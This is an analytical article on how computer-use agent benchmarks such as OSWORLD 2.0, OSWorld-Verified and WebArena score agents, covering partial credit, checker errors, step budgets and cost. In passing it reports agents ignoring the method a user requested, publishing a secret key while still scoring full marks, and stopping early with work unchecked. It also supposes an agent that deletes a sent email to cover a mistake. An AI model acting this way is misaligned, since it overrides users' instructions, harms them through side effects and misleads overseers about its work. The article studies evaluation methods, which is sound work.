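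Each completed task has a partial score of 1, so completed tasks account for 20.6 of the agent's 54.8 points. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks that the agent didn't complete, an average of 0.43 per task. The average unfinished run therefore earned less than half the credit, although *OSWORLD 2.0* calls strict completion the hard "last mile". Other models did no better. Across the four whose behaviour the XLANG Lab analysed, the median score was 0.44 among runs that earned any credit.

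By August 2026, the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score. The gap was still about 33 points, but the same subtraction gives an average of 0.60 on unfinished tasks. The newer model completed more tasks and also got further on the ones it didn't complete. (No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does, so the leaderboard probably leaves out runs without a score. Small differences between its entries deserve some caution for that reason.)

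### What unfinished work is worth

The main argument for partial credit is that agents can fail at very different points. Wei and colleagues score a run by the share of its checks that pass, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed similar shares of the tasks, 68.3% and 64.4%, but their average partial scores were 88.4% and 76.6%. On the tasks they didn't complete, this works out to an average score of 63% for GPT-5.4 and 34% for Sonnet. The difference is useful to developers because an agent that usually fails near the end of a task needs different improvements from one that gets most of the task wrong.

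Faulty checkers also distort partial scores less than binary ones. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects good work 1% of the time, independently. A perfect agent's partial score falls by one percentage point on average, but its binary completion rate falls to 0.99²⁷, or 76%. *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark for AI coworkers with 6 to 29 checkers per task, reports both kinds of score and warns that one brittle check can make an agent fail a whole task under binary scoring. In the DS-2019 visa task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 dealt correctly with the missing money but lost some credit because of how the checker handled equivalent forms of an answer.

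However, someone has to choose the weights, and that takes judgement. Counting every check equally, as Wei and colleagues do, still requires judgement about how to divide the task into checks, since splitting one requirement into three checks triples its weight.

Easy checkpoints can also inflate the score. Suppose the spreadsheet job for Dana has four equal checkpoints:

- The dates are in order.
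- Each order still has its own details.
- Dana has the file.
- Nobody else has the file.

If the agent sorts only the date column and sends the result, it scores 0.75, though Dana would be better off with the unsorted file. An agent that does nothing scores 0.5 because the orders are intact and nobody else has received anything.

The value of a nearly finished job depends on what is wrong or missing. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent scored 0.76 on an expense claim that it submitted with the wrong location for the daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments. A finance office might correct that in a minute or send the whole claim back. A support bracket drawn in FreeCAD, a design program, scored 0.35. Its holes and overall dimensions were mostly right, but its main cylinder had the wrong diameter, so a machinist who trusted the file would make a useless part.

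The video with the spiders earned 0.69. The user had said they were scared of spiders, but the agent put the black box on the wrong side of the picture about eight seconds into the video. Moving that box would fix the mistake, but the user doesn't get a list of failed checkpoints, so they would have to watch the video to find the spider, which is what they wanted to avoid. Neither kind of score accounts for how hard it is for the user to find the mistake.

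Some benchmarks try to build such priorities into the weights. *ClawMark* gives fixed high weights to "red-line" conditions, which an agent must not violate, so a run that crosses a red line scores well below 1 even if it passes every other check. This keeps many easy successes from masking a serious violation, but someone still has to decide how much the violation should lower the score.

The choice of score can change which agent ranks higher. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completed 36.89% of tasks on its "high" reasoning setting and 33.33% on the more intensive "xhigh" setting. But "xhigh" had the higher partial score, 73.11% to 68.92%. The difference in binary completion is only about four tasks, so it may be due to chance. Binary completion is still the better measure for someone deciding whether to hand over a job without checking the result. The partial score is more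 useful to someone who plans to finish the work or improve the agent.

### The score for doing nothing

The Dana example suggests testing any set of checkpoints by running the checker on the untouched starting state. Any points awarded there are credit for no work. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports no result for an idle agent, which is a pity because the test needs no AI model and costs almost nothing to run.

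The published results give some indirect evidence of how much credit the starting state earns. MiniMax M3 scored zero on 45% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 19%. An idle agent would also score zero on those tasks, unless the models destroyed something that was already earning credit. So the starting state probably earns nothing on a large share of the benchmark, but MiniMax's scores don't show whether it earns anything on the other 55%. MiniMax's average partial score was only 22.3%, and it would be good to know how much of that an idle agent would have earned.

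More recent work tests for this kind of problem before scoring any agent. *OS-Helix* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model that reviews checkers. One rule is that a checker should give a low reward to the initial state, an empty file, a partly finished file, or the right file in the wrong place. *EnvOS* (2026) runs its scoring code on known corruptions and near misses, and on correct results that should pass. It also runs simple scripts with deliberate limitations to see whether a task exposes the weakness it is meant to test.

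It is sometimes reasonable for the starting state to earn some credit. A benchmark should check that an agent didn't damage the orders, and that condition holds before the agent begins. One remedy is to merge conditions, so that the checkpoint becomes "Dana has a file in which the orders are intact", which an idle agent fails. But an agent that sorts the orders correctly and never sends them also loses the credit for keeping them intact, so merging makes partial scores less detailed.

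### What the final state leaves out

Sometimes the user cares about how a task is done. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that was told to use GIMP to cut a section from a video but used the command-line tool ffmpeg instead. A checker that looks only at the clip can't detect this. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, one run earned full marks for a hotel booking after the agent called the website's hidden programming interface instead of using its buttons.

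A checker can enforce a method if the method leaves evidence in the final state. Another task in *OSWORLD 2.0* has the agent follow a tutorial on animating objects in a presentation. GPT-5.5 instead inserted a series of ready-made pictures that imitated the effect. It lost credit because the checker required editable objects and the saved presentation contained images. Such a check works only if its writer knows what evidence the proper method leaves.

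Side effects are a similar problem. Xie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their checkers did little to catch unnecessary damage, because they had found no efficient way to detect it across a whole computer. Later checkers look for particular kinds of damage. *OSGuard* (2026) takes existing OSWorld tasks, adds something the agent could harm, and checks afterwards that it is intact. One task, for example, is to clear the YouTube history from a browser. *OSGuard* adds visits to other sites to that browser's history, so an agent that wipes the whole history fails. Other checks compare file hashes, folder permissions and settings.

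*WorldBench* (2026) uses a more general comparison, reporting both the pass rate and a *preservation rate*, the share of tasks in which every file the agent had no reason to touch is still intact. Its combined score gives a run full credit only if the agent did the job and left the other files alone. This is easier to interpret than a pass rate with a separate safety report. *OSWORLD 2.0* keeps its eight safety checks separate, and one run scored 1.0 even though the agent had published a secret key along with its code.

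Comparing files before and after a run catches deletions and unwanted edits, but it can miss effects outside the computer. If an agent emails a salary list to the wrong person and then deletes the message from the Sent folder, every file on the desktop may still be correct.

Luck is harder to detect, because if an agent guesses correctly between two cost centres on a form, the submitted form is identical to one from an agent that looked up the answer. Strict completion gives some protection when a task has many checkpoints. An agent that has to guess on ten two-way choices will get them all right about once in a thousand runs. Partial credit gives much less protection, because each guess still earns half of its weight on average. Running the same task several times helps, since a guessing agent will get different results across runs.

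### Why programs do most of the judging

An ordinary program can't evaluate some checkpoints, such as whether an edited image looks right or whether an email suits the situation. For these, *OSWORLD 2.0* gives a model judge a checklist of yes-or-no items. The judge's decisions make up 11.53% of the total score across the benchmark and no more than half of the score for any one task.

The limit exists mainly because a program is easier to trust than a model. A well-written program returns the same verdict every time for the same final state, and anyone who disagrees can read the code. Wei and colleagues warn that a model's verdict can change with the wording of its prompt and is hard to audit. A model may also accept a result that looks plausible in a screenshot but is wrong in the underlying file. To reduce these risks, the XLANG Lab tested each judge prompt on correct results and on wrong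 results easily mistaken for correct ones, and accepted only prompts that were consistently accurate.

*ClawMark* uses no model judges. Its verdicts are repeatable, but it can test only work that a program can check. *WorldBench* uses programs to check files, spreadsheet cells and calendar entries, and a model to judge messages and notes. This division seems sensible, because a search for required phrases would reject many good messages and accept some bad ones.

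The 11.53% limit protects the partial score from the model judge's errors much better than it protects binary completion. If the judge got every decision wrong, the average partial score would be off by at most 11.53 points. But a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so one wrong decision on even a low-weight checkpoint can change the binary result.

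## Audits of recorded pass and fail verdicts

A checker can pass a run in which the agent didn't complete the task, or fail one in which it did, and the score doesn't reveal these errors. To find out how often they happen, researchers review the screenshots and actions from runs that a benchmark has already scored and judge for themselves whether the agent completed the task.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong.

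### 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues drew 158 public runs, used eight to settle the labelling rules, and then left those eight out. They spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. Of the remaining 150 runs, 57 came from three agents' attempts at OSWorld-Verified, the 2025 revision of the original OSWorld tasks. The other 93 came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of web-agent recordings from several benchmarks, including WebArena, which uses working copies of sites such as shops and forums; VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on pictures; WorkArena, which covers office work on the ServiceNow platform; and AssistantBench, which asks questions that require the live web.

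Each run received one of four labels:

- **Genuine failure:** the agent did not do what was asked.
- **False negative:** the agent did it, but the checker rejected the result.
- **Broken task:** the task was impossible, the reference answer was out of date, or the environment blocked the agent.
- **Unclear:** the recording did not settle the matter.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models' labels differed in verdict or cause, plus 30 sampled from the rest. If the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

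| Benchmark | Failures audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

False negatives made up 10.7% of the failures and broken tasks 4.7%, for a combined 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The intervals for single benchmarks are wider. By the same formula, the interval is 10% to 29% for OSWorld, where 10 of 57 verdicts were wrong, and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, where none were. The combined figure also depends on how many runs Dong and colleagues chose to take from each benchmark.

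The causes of the errors differed across benchmarks. In WebArena, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five but was marked as failing because the checker matched text too strictly. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. The OSWorld checkers mostly erred by rejecting valid solutions that their writers had not anticipated.

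One OSWorld task, displaying the battery percentage, was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery, so the folder where Linux lists power supplies was empty. Dong and colleagues count two broken runs but describe only this one impossible OSWorld task, so both runs may be attempts at it by different agents. If the sample contains other repeated tasks, the 57 runs provide less information than runs of 57 separate tasks would, and the interval should be somewhat wider.

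### How far the labellers agreed

The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the runs, with a κ of 0.71. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they reviewed, with a κ of 0.59. Agreement between people and models was lower. Depending on the pair, a human group and a model agreed on 76.0% to 81.7% of the runs, with a κ between 0.19 and 0.32. (When most runs really are failures, two raters will often agree by chance, so κ can be low even when raw agreement looks high.)

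Dong and colleagues point out that the 104 runs include every disagreement between the models, which makes them harder than a random sample. This explains less of the disagreement between people and models than it seems to, because the models gave different verdicts on only 11 of the 150 runs (92.7% agreement). On the other 63 of the 74 disputed runs, they differed only on why the agent had failed. Each human group disagreed with each model on at least 19 verdicts, so at least eight of those must have been on runs where the two models agreed on the verdict. People and models seem to have applied somewhat different standards of success, and 46 of the final labels are based on the models alone.

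On the same 104 runs, Claude found eight wrong verdicts, GPT-5.5 and one of the human groups found 14 each, and the other human group found 21. The published interval accounts for chance in which runs were drawn, but not for this disagreement between reviewers. The audit is good evidence that benchmarks mark a noticeable share of successful runs as failures, but weaker evidence that the share of wrong verdicts is close to 15%.

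### Checking the passes

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot detect false positives, because they sampled only runs recorded as failures. An audit like this can only raise a score, so the corrected score will be too high if the checkers also passed some bad runs.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs, including both passes and failures. The experts rejected about 16% of the runs that the checkers had passed. The checkers had also passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful.

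The published WebArena percentages correspond to 310 runs, of which the checkers passed 81, or 26.1%. The experts rejected 17 of those passes and accepted 55 of the 229 failures, which makes 119 successes, or 38.4%. Auditing only the failures would have given 136 successes, or 43.9%, which is more than five points too high.

This calculation also provides a reassuring check on the later audit, because separate labellers reached similar results. The 55 wrong failures are 24% of the total, and Dong and colleagues found 22% in their much smaller sample from the same collection. For VisualWebArena, the corresponding figures are 15% and 13%.

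Wrong verdicts affect some agents more than others. Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under WebArena's checkers (29.5% versus 25.6%), but a lower one when the experts judged the results (33.3% versus 42.3%).

Expert labels can be wrong too. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 of the collection's apparently successful runs and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Only one person checked this small sample, but the result suggests that the collection's experts may have been a little lenient. If so, the checkers' false positives are more common than 16%.

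The evidence from desktop tasks is more favourable to the checkers. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every run that the OSWorld-Verified checkers had passed, to get reliable labels for testing an AI verifier, and found no false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone accounted for about 200 of these passes. No errors in 200 passes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, assuming that the reviewers would have noticed an error.

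The fail verdicts seemed much less accurate than the pass verdicts. Two researchers reviewed about 159 of Claude's failed runs and agreed that 34 of them, or 21%, were successes. Counting these as passes would raise Claude's score from 55.9% to about 65%. In one case, the agent switched Chrome's language to Korean from the command line instead of through the settings menu. In another, it named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not among the accepted spellings. Some cases are more debatable. In one, the agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the checker examined only C. The instruction didn't specify a column, but many people would consider the gap a mistake.

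The kind of checker probably explains much of the difference between web and desktop results. Many web tasks end in a short answer or a web address, which an agent can get right without doing everything the task requires. OSWorld's checkers mostly compare files and settings. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* upheld all of the passes in WorkArena, which also checks stored records, but only a quarter of those in AssistantBench, which matches answers against a reference.

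Still, a clean audit shows only that these agents didn't find the gaps. Reviewers can also miss an undeserved pass on an impossible task, where an agent passes by giving up, whatever its reason. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) found that a weaker model scored much higher than a stronger one on the impossible tasks in a Windows benchmark, and removed all of them from its revised version of the benchmark.

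### Three hundred repairs to OSWorld

Both desktop audits include runs from OSWorld, a benchmark that its builders had already repaired. According to the XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the lab spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, but users still reported about 300 problems in the following 15 months. A team of roughly ten people took about two months to fix them.

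Some of the problems came from websites that changed their layouts, blocked the agents as robots or removed features that a task needed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, and estimated that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, a loss that large would require the agent to have done all 13 tasks correctly.

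Other faults had been in the tasks from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but didn't say what to do about the blank line between them, so a correct solution could fail. Another began with the harness pressing the down arrow eight times to position the cursor, which went wrong if the document had not finished loading. The lab had also listed customising the background in VS Code as impossible, until agents did it by installing an extension. Under that listing, an agent that did the job failed and an agent that gave up passed.

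The lab says it mostly changed the checkers, and rewrote instructions only when it had to, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI's 2025 review, *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?*, says the July update changed most of the instructions, and about another 10% had changed since. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Either way, a rise in scores from before July 2025 to after it reflects changes in the benchmark as well as in the agents.

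The 300 reports are not a random sample of OSWorld's faults. Many came from companies that build agents, such as Moonshot AI, ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have good reason to report correct work that was marked as failed, but little reason to report a pass their agent didn't deserve. Most of the XLANG Lab's examples of bad scoring are indeed correct work marked as failed. The lab adds that many users never reported problems, and that some changed the tasks in their own copies to get higher scores.

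### What Epoch AI found in the repaired tasks

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks, not any particular set of runs. One author reviewed all 361 tasks, a second assessed a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, a rate it describes as normal for an AI benchmark.

Some of these errors make a task too hard to pass. In one task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the start and end times to be set to noon. In another, Epoch AI calculated an average-filled median price of 25.27, while the reference answer was 24.93. Other errors make a task too easy. In one such task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on an over-enlarged spreadsheet, but the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

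Epoch AI's 10% is a share of all tasks, while the 17.5% from Dong and colleagues is a share of failed runs, so the two can't be compared directly. A faulty task may also produce the right verdict. For example, an agent that never reaches the car-rental site should fail regardless of what the checker requires about noon.

Many other instructions are ambiguous but not broken. For example, aligning "the first textbox" on a slide to the right could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether this was a fair question. Ambiguity could affect more than 28% of the tasks, which they argue is the maximum because people completed 72% of the original set. People can pass an ambiguous task by guessing the intended meaning.

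The review also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. Installing a VS Code extension from a file, for example, takes one command. An agent that has found a spreadsheet file can write a short script to fill each blank cell with the value above it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no tool for running code.

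These passes are correct, so an audit of verdicts would not change them, but they are another reason not to treat a high OSWorld score as evidence of skill with windows and menus. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of the tasks depend on live web data.

### Correcting a score

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the OSWorld tasks, which leaves 16.5% as failures. Suppose that 14% of those failures were wrong, the share of false negatives that Dong and colleagues found among their OSWorld runs. Then

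corrected score = 83.5 + 0.14 × 16.5 ≈ 85.8%

Given the sample size, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%, which would put the corrected score between 84.7% and 87.7%. Broken tasks should be removed from the total rather than counted as passes, because the agent didn't complete them. At the audited rate of 2 in 57 failures, removing them raises the score slightly further, to 86.3%. All these figures assume that every pass was deserved. If 2% of the passes were wrong, the score would drop by 1.7 points, cancelling most of the correction.

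The more serious difficulty is that the 14% came from other agents. Let *q* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, and *e* the share of those that the checker wrongly rejects. If there are no false positives, the recorded score is q(1 − e), and

share of failures that are wrong = qe / (1 − q(1 − e))

When *e* is 5% and an agent completes half the tasks, 4.8% of its recorded failures are actually successes. If the agent completes 90% of the tasks, 31% are. The checker's error rate is the same in both cases, but the stronger agent has far fewer genuine failures.

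The audit by Cui and colleagues fits this pattern. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.5, they tested the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 22.4%. Their accuracy figures for various AI judges, which are slightly inconsistent, imply that 21 to 30 of UI-TARS's roughly 280 fail verdicts were wrong. That is 8% to 11%, compared with 21% of Claude's on the same tasks.

Another reasonable-looking way to use the old audit is to carry over *e*. In that audit, the checkers rejected 34 of the roughly 236 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 really completed, or 14.4%. If they did the same to an agent with a recorded score of 83.5%, its true score would be 83.5/0.856, or about 97.6%, compared with 85.8% under the first method.

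The higher figure is hard to believe. If checkers rejected 14.4% of good work, even a perfect agent would score only 85.6%, but Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists one agent at 90.2%. The checkers must reject less of that agent's good work, unless many of its passes are undeserved. The lab may have fixed more checkers, or newer agents may have learned to produce results that checkers accept. The rejection rate could also rise, since a more capable agent may find valid solutions that nobody planned for.

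The share of failures overturned on review can vary considerably. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) also reviewed only failures, in their case those of GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four setups. They overturned a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. They overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%, less than half the rate that Dong and colleagues found for older agents on WebArena.

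The errors were also unevenly spread across the setups. In one comparison, the agent's recorded score fell from 49 to 43 out of 165 when the step limit rose from 15 to 25. After the review, the scores were 58 and 57. Applying a fixed correction to both setups would have kept most of the apparent drop.

As agents improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of their failures, even if the benchmark stays the same. If 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass, they account for about 6% of failures at a score of 12%, which was the best agent's score in 2024. They account for 30% of failures at a score of 83.5%, and just over half at 90.2%. At that point, most of the failures a developer reads to find out what to improve are on tasks that no improvement to the agent would fix.

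The same problem arises in coding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If a benchmark has many broken tasks, a small lead near the top may reflect how an agent happens to handle them.

All the desktop audits here cover the older, mostly short tasks. Error rates could be quite different in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the many checkpoints give the checker more chances to reject a good run but also make it harder for a bad one to pass. The lab looked for both kinds of error before release, but finding and fixing faults doesn't establish what share of the recorded verdicts are wrong. Measuring that share would require checking a sample of both passes and failures from agents about as strong as the ones being compared.

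## How scores change with task length, step budget and test setup

Even when every verdict is right, an agent's score depends on how long the tasks are, how many steps the agent may take and how the testers set up the runs. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the best agents have little room left to improve. In the official results that Yutori copied in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. The one agent above Fable 5, at 90.2%, can also run code. R&D World (2026) collected the laboratories' own figures in June, which were similar: 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. (A Fable 5 run is not always Fable 5 throughout. If a safety filter reacts partway, Opus 4.8 takes over.)

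On long tasks, Opus 5 still led the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard in early December 2026, with the same 44.33% binary completion and 77.67% partial score as in August. The leaderboard did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but their developers have reported scores for slightly older models. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% binary completion and a 77.9% partial score. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a partial score of 72.6% but no completion rate.

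A partial score can be mistaken for a completion rate when only the partial score is given. In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that Simular's agent Sai had a 73% "success rate" and concluded that it could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human help. According to Steel.dev, the 73% is Sai's partial score, and its completion rate is 28.25%. Both numbers come from Simular, which helped build the benchmark.

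### Five partial scores for one model

Opus 5 has at least five published partial scores on *OSWORLD 2.0*. Two are on the leaderboard, and the others come from Steel.dev, OpenAI and a copy of Anthropic's results table on the site Tabbit.

| Test of Opus 5 | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, maximum reasoning, first entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Leaderboard, maximum reasoning, second entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
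| Anthropic, average of five runs | not given | 70.6% |
| Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Benchmark's authors, offline tasks only | not given | 70.2% |

The leaderboard lists each of Opus 5's five reasoning settings twice, with partial scores 4 to 9 points apart. The two entries have identical labels, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev attributes the lower one to Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark.

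Differences in the benchmark's tasks and grading may explain part of the spread in scores across all five tests. Steel.dev warns that the releases of 24 June and 8 August differ in tasks and grading. OpenAI used only the August tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 results.

Fable 5.1's partial score is 5.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but differences in test setup could account for the whole lead. Between Anthropic's July and September reports, Opus 5 went from 70.6% to 75.4% and Fable 5 from 66.1% to 72.9%, so a different setup seems to shift scores by about five to seven points. The two models may be equally good at these tasks, or either may be better.

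### What a larger step budget buys

The XLANG Lab tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The table gives binary completion first and partial score second. For Navigator n2, the table gives only partial scores, which the agent's maker, Yutori, reported in its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% / 46.7% | 13.0% / 49.5% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
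| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single calls | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3, single calls | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
| Navigator n2, batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 appears more than twice as good as Opus 4.7, but with 500 steps they are about equal. GPT-5.5 averages only 95 steps per task, so the lower limit rarely affects it, whereas Opus 4.7 averages 318 when allowed 500. Someone who saw only the 150-step results would badly underestimate Opus 4.7.

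The 150-step limit also lets some agents take more actions than others. An agent restricted to one tool call per step can make at most 150 calls. Opus 4.8 with batching averages 4.7 calls per step and could make about 700 at that rate. Limiting tool calls, time or money instead would make the comparison fairer, though each limit would favour a different kind of agent.

Raising the step limit helps less as the limit grows. Opus 4.7 went from 5 completed tasks to 14 when the limit rose from 150 to 300 steps, but raising it to 500 added only one more. Its partial score rose by nine points with that second increase, so the agent was still making progress, but seldom enough to finish another task.

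The recordings help to explain this. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs for *OSWORLD 2.0*, and people checked the labels. It marked only 26 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs as seriously limited by steps or time, and 86 as stopping too early, with important work unfinished or unchecked. A run can have both labels, but a larger budget does not help an agent that declares itself done with half of its steps left.

Scores level off in the same way on the short tasks. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2%, 43.9% and 41.4% with the same budgets. Its drop from 50 steps to 100 may be chance, since each score comes from a single run, but it may also have spoiled some finished work with the extra steps.

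### Batching, tokens and cost

Batching improves completion only slightly, if at all. Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks with single calls and 20.6% with batching, a difference of about two tasks. Its partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. For Opus 4.7, completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but the partial score stayed at about 49%. Batching had a much clearer effect on the number of steps, which it roughly halved for both models. Fewer steps mean fewer waits for the model, during which the screen may change.

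Cost depends on more than how much the model writes. These figures are for the 500-step limit, and the last column is the cost per task divided by the completion rate.

| Agent | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 224,000 | $72.40 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 150,000 | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 37,100 | $25.50 | about $195 |
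| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single calls | 185,900 | $22.30 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3, single calls | 70,800 | $2.40 | about $50 |

*OSWORLD 2.0* calls GPT-5.5 the most token-efficient agent by a wide margin. This is true of output tokens, since GPT-5.5 produces a quarter as many as Opus 4.7. But it costs three-quarters as much per task, and slightly more per completed task. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5's 37,100 output tokens would cost less than $2. Most of its $25.50 cost is presumably for input, since the model has to process screenshots and the history of the run repeatedly.

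MiniMax M3 costs $50 per completed task, but that figure excludes the time users spend checking its results. It completes only 5 of the 108 tasks, so a user who must check every result has to go through 103 failures to find the five successes. Simular's figures for Sai, $15.70 per task and 28.25% completion, work out to about $56 per completed task, with far fewer failures to check.

*OSWORLD 2.0* also concludes that extra inference raises partial credit but not completion. Its numbers don't really support this. Opus 4.8 writes six times as much as GPT-5.5 and its partial score is only 5 points higher, but it completes 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Comparing two different models also can't show what either would gain by writing more. Opus 5's leaderboard entries are better evidence because they vary the reasoning setting within one model. In the lower-scoring entry for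 each setting, the partial score rises from 54.9% at the lowest setting to 68.3% at the highest, and completion rises from 22.3% to 31.4%.

### Speed

Two agents with the same score can take very different amounts of time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on *OSWORLD 2.0* and GPT-5.6 Sol needs 75. Astra also has the higher partial score (72.6% to 65.7%). These times come from a simulation of response delays and cover only the offline tasks.

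A skilled person takes about 96 minutes to finish the median task in the full benchmark. Comparing this with Astra's 40-minute runs overstates the time saved, because many of those runs don't finish the task and the user has to spend time finding and fixing whatever is wrong.

The benchmark's standard setup was not designed to compare agents' speed, and the XLANG Lab's harness pauses for three seconds after every action. Opus 4.7 averages 318 actions when it makes them one at a time, so pauses take up about 16 minutes of an average run. Shortening them would make the agent faster without improving the model, but the agent might then click before the page has loaded.

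### Longer tasks

Completion falls steeply as tasks get longer. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the lab's chart completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

The paper describes task length as a "hard limit" for agents. A steady rate of mistakes could produce a similar result. Suppose an agent completes 22% of 40-minute tasks and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of work. Then it completes 0.22², or about 5%, of 80-minute tasks and 0.3% of 150-minute tasks. If the agent halves its rate of fatal mistakes, it completes 47% of the 40-minute tasks and 6% of the 150-minute ones. So an agent that almost never completes long tasks can start to complete some of them by making fewer fatal mistakes, without gaining any ability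 specific to long tasks.

Longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing more programs or more specialised knowledge. A score of zero on a small group of tasks is weak evidence that the true success rate is near zero. If the longest group has 15 tasks, an agent with a 10% chance of completing each task will fail all 15 about a fifth of the time.

These results are for models from the first half of 2026. Opus 5 completes about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, but the leaderboard doesn't break its score down by task length. Opus 5 may well have completed some of the longest tasks.

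### Easy for people, hard for agents

The XLANG Lab also compared how hard each task is for people and for agents. It rated a task easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes them more than two hours. It rated a task easy for agents if the average partial score of five models was above 0.7 and hard if the average was below 0.3. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

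Of the tasks that are easy for people, 11.1% are easy for agents, 44.4% are medium and 44.4% are hard. These percentages match one ninth, four ninths and four ninths, so the 11.1% probably represents one task. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the only group sizes that fit the published percentages are 9 tasks that are easy for people, 61 that are medium and 38 that are hard. The 95% interval for one task in nine is about 2% to 44%.

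The definition of "easy for agents" is also strict, because it averages scores across five models and counts weak models as much as strong ones. If three models complete a task perfectly and the other two score 0.2, the average is 0.68, and the task counts as medium.

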